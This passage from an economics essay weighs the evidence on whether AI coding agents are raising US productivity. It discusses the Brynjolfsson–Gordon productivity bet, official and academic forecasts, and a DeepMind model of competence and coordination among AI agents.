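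How many industries must show gains depends on the size of the national gain. An industry that produces 6% of output would have to grow about 17 percentage points a year faster to add one point to national growth by itself. A lasting one-point acceleration therefore almost certainly needs gains in many industries, but a 0.3-point acceleration could come from one or two.

Industries that use a lot of AI were often growing quickly already, so comparisons by intensity of use have to allow for earlier growth. Comparing individual firms would be more informative. If productivity growth at individual firms has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers could detect a gap of 0.8 points in a single year by comparing 5,000 heavy users with 5,000 light users. The gap might still reflect better management at the heavy users. An AI supplier could rule this out by giving agents to a random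 half of the firms that apply for them, and researchers could then track the sales, purchases and hours of both halves.

Timing is the hardest test for the claim that agents explain the whole pickup. Carollo and colleagues think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Daniel Rock, an economist who has worked with Brynjolfsson, thinks the recent statistics reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a geekway newsletter by a business partner of both men. If he is right, the timing of the pickup fits an effect of AI but not of coding agents.

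A recession would complicate all these comparisons. If output falls by 3% and hours fall by 5%, output per hour rises by about 2% even though the economy has shrunk. The gain can disappear when firms rehire. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks the rise and fall in measured productivity during the pandemic was probably mostly spurious for similar reasons, including changes in who was working. The fairest comparison is therefore between one peak of the business cycle and the next, which can be a decade apart.

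Data from other countries could provide an answer sooner. If productivity growth rose in several countries that use agents heavily but not in similar countries that use them lightly, American hiring or data centres could not easily explain the difference. Faster growth in a single country would be weak evidence, because local events can easily change a country's growth by more than agents would.

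### Forecasts that the data can settle

Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have a public bet on productivity in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private US businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so the growth rate would have to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, although he thought the gains would take time to appear.

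Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. After its March 2026 revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2% a year, and the average has stayed close to that since. He wins if growth averages more than about 1.0% a year from now until the end of 2029. Growth at the 2010s rate would be just enough. If new revisions lowered the average so far to 2.0%, he would need about 1.4%.

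In *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people together gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning the bet. That looks low given this arithmetic, though a forecast from so few people is weak evidence. The bet's outcome also can't show whether AI was the cause. Much of the growth that put Brynjolfsson ahead came before coding agents existed, so he could win even if they add nothing to productivity.

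Gordon is known for pessimism, but his 2010 forecast was too optimistic about the following decade. He predicted growth of 2.05% a year for the same part of the economy between 2007 and 2027 (Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*). Business-sector growth has averaged roughly 1.7% since 2007, and even a very strong 2027 could not make up the difference.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for Congress, added a productivity adjustment for AI to its main forecast for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The paper warns that the government is counting on productivity gains from AI to offset the costs of trade barriers and lower immigration, and that those policies will be much more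 expensive if the gains don't arrive.

Economists disagree about whether AI can match the computer boom. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, expects it to fall short because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful and expect generative AI to raise productivity growth. They find suggestive evidence that it is both a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and a new method of invention. Several years of productivity growth of around 3% would count against Frey's forecast, but a small rise would be compatible with both forecasts.

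Some forecasts are far higher. Amodei thinks AI could raise GDP growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more, according to Moll and Imas (2026) in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and treat 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. At that baseline, if hours worked grow by 0.5% a year, output per hour would rise by about 3.5–4.5% a year, faster than in the computer boom.

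The most extreme forecasts are the easiest to test, since a year of 10% growth would stand out from any normal variation. Modest forecasts are much harder to test. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which is less than half a point a year. A gain that small would take more than 100 quarters to detect in the national data.

Early growth is also a poor guide to later growth. Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a set of webinar slides, notes that self-reinforcing growth and growth held back by weak links could be hard to tell apart for many years. Suppose that in both cases the yearly growth rate starts at 1.5% and rises by a tenth of its value each year, reaching 2.4% after five years. If weak links then stop the increase, growth stays at 2.4%, but if the increase continues, growth reaches 3.9% by year ten and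 10% by year twenty.

### Individual skill and working together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that how AI improves may matter more than the growth rate so far. It distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers or AI agents work together. The argument depends on two thresholds. AI crosses the first when it becomes better than every person at the tasks, and the second when larger teams of agents always produce more per agent.

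In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer has the opposite scores. Competence depends heavily on the weaker skill, so each person working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI can therefore be more competent than the average person but less competent than a human organisation, which helps explain how AI can score highly on tests while the economy changes little.

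The size of a team matters because larger teams can divide work more finely but have more trouble coordinating. In the illustrative formula:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L is competence, m is the number of workers or agents, and c is coordination. Output per worker peaks when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. The table shows the result with competence fixed at 5.

| Coordination | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size |
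|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Doubling competence doubles output per worker but doesn't change a firm's best size. Once coordination passes 1, a firm always gains by adding agents, provided it can sell what they make. In the paper's simulations, one huge firm then takes over the largest market, while human firms can survive in smaller ones.

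Imas and colleagues think AI agents still coordinate poorly. They cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and a finding that adding agents helped roughly half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. Those failure rates come from a 2025 study, and agents have improved since. But in September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the leading edge of AI to coordination among agents.

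The model gives a reason to measure how output changes as a company adds agents, which tests of a single agent can't show. It is much less useful for predicting when growth will accelerate, because its firms reorganise without delay and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts. Passing the threshold might also make only a modest difference. With coordination at 1.04, their formula implies that a firm of a million agents produces about a third more per agent than a firm of a thousand.

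Change could still be abrupt, which would make past growth a poor guide to future growth. In one simulation, the number of human specialists employed stays at twelve as AI coordination improves, then falls to zero when all-AI firms become cheaper. In another, where AI's task skills improve instead, the number falls gradually.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. In the model, specialists' pay falls by 30% when AI first reaches average human ability, although everyone keeps their job. Pay at US software publishers rose in 2025, but a shift towards senior staff could explain that. A better test would track the pay of programmers with the same experience at firms that use agents heavily and at firms that do not.
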